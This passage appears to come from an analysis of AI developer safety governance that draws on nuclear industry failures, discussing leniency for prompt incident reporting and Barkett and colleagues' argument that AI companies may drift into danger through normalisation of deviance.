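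Lenient treatment of prompt reports would have helped staff trapped by an earlier lie, like TEPCO's in 1998 or Chubu's after 2019. It would not have changed much at Davis-Besse, where the operator feared a shutdown more than a fine. Much of the harm to AI developers from an admission comes from public anger, hostile letters from politicians and lost customers, which no regulator can prevent. Leniency should also depend on how quickly a developer reports. OpenAI first mentioned the German wiki the day after outsiders had exposed it, and leniency for reports that late would encourage developers to wait.

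### Faults that nobody hides

All these remedies assume that somebody knows about a problem. Barkett and colleagues are more worried about companies that follow every safety procedure and still drift into danger. They apply Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to AI developers and look for four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, divisions between teams that keep warnings from people who could act, and outside oversight that weakens over time. They argue that operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling odd readings with informal fixes that nobody reported or analysed. OpenAI's failure to connect the warnings of May, June and July 2026 fits the third cause well.

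One proposal is for companies to answer every safety objection in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. The second step is the important one, because Yuri Cherkashov's 1984 letter answered concerns about the RBMK's control rods in writing, and the rods stayed as they were. The engineers had nobody with both the power and the inclination to overrule him.

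Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, since companies learning from experience might also revise their safety policies often. They suggest looking at when the changes happen. A developer is probably learning if its policies change after new safety findings, and probably drifting if they loosen after a competitor's release. Old versions of many of these policies are public, so anyone could check.
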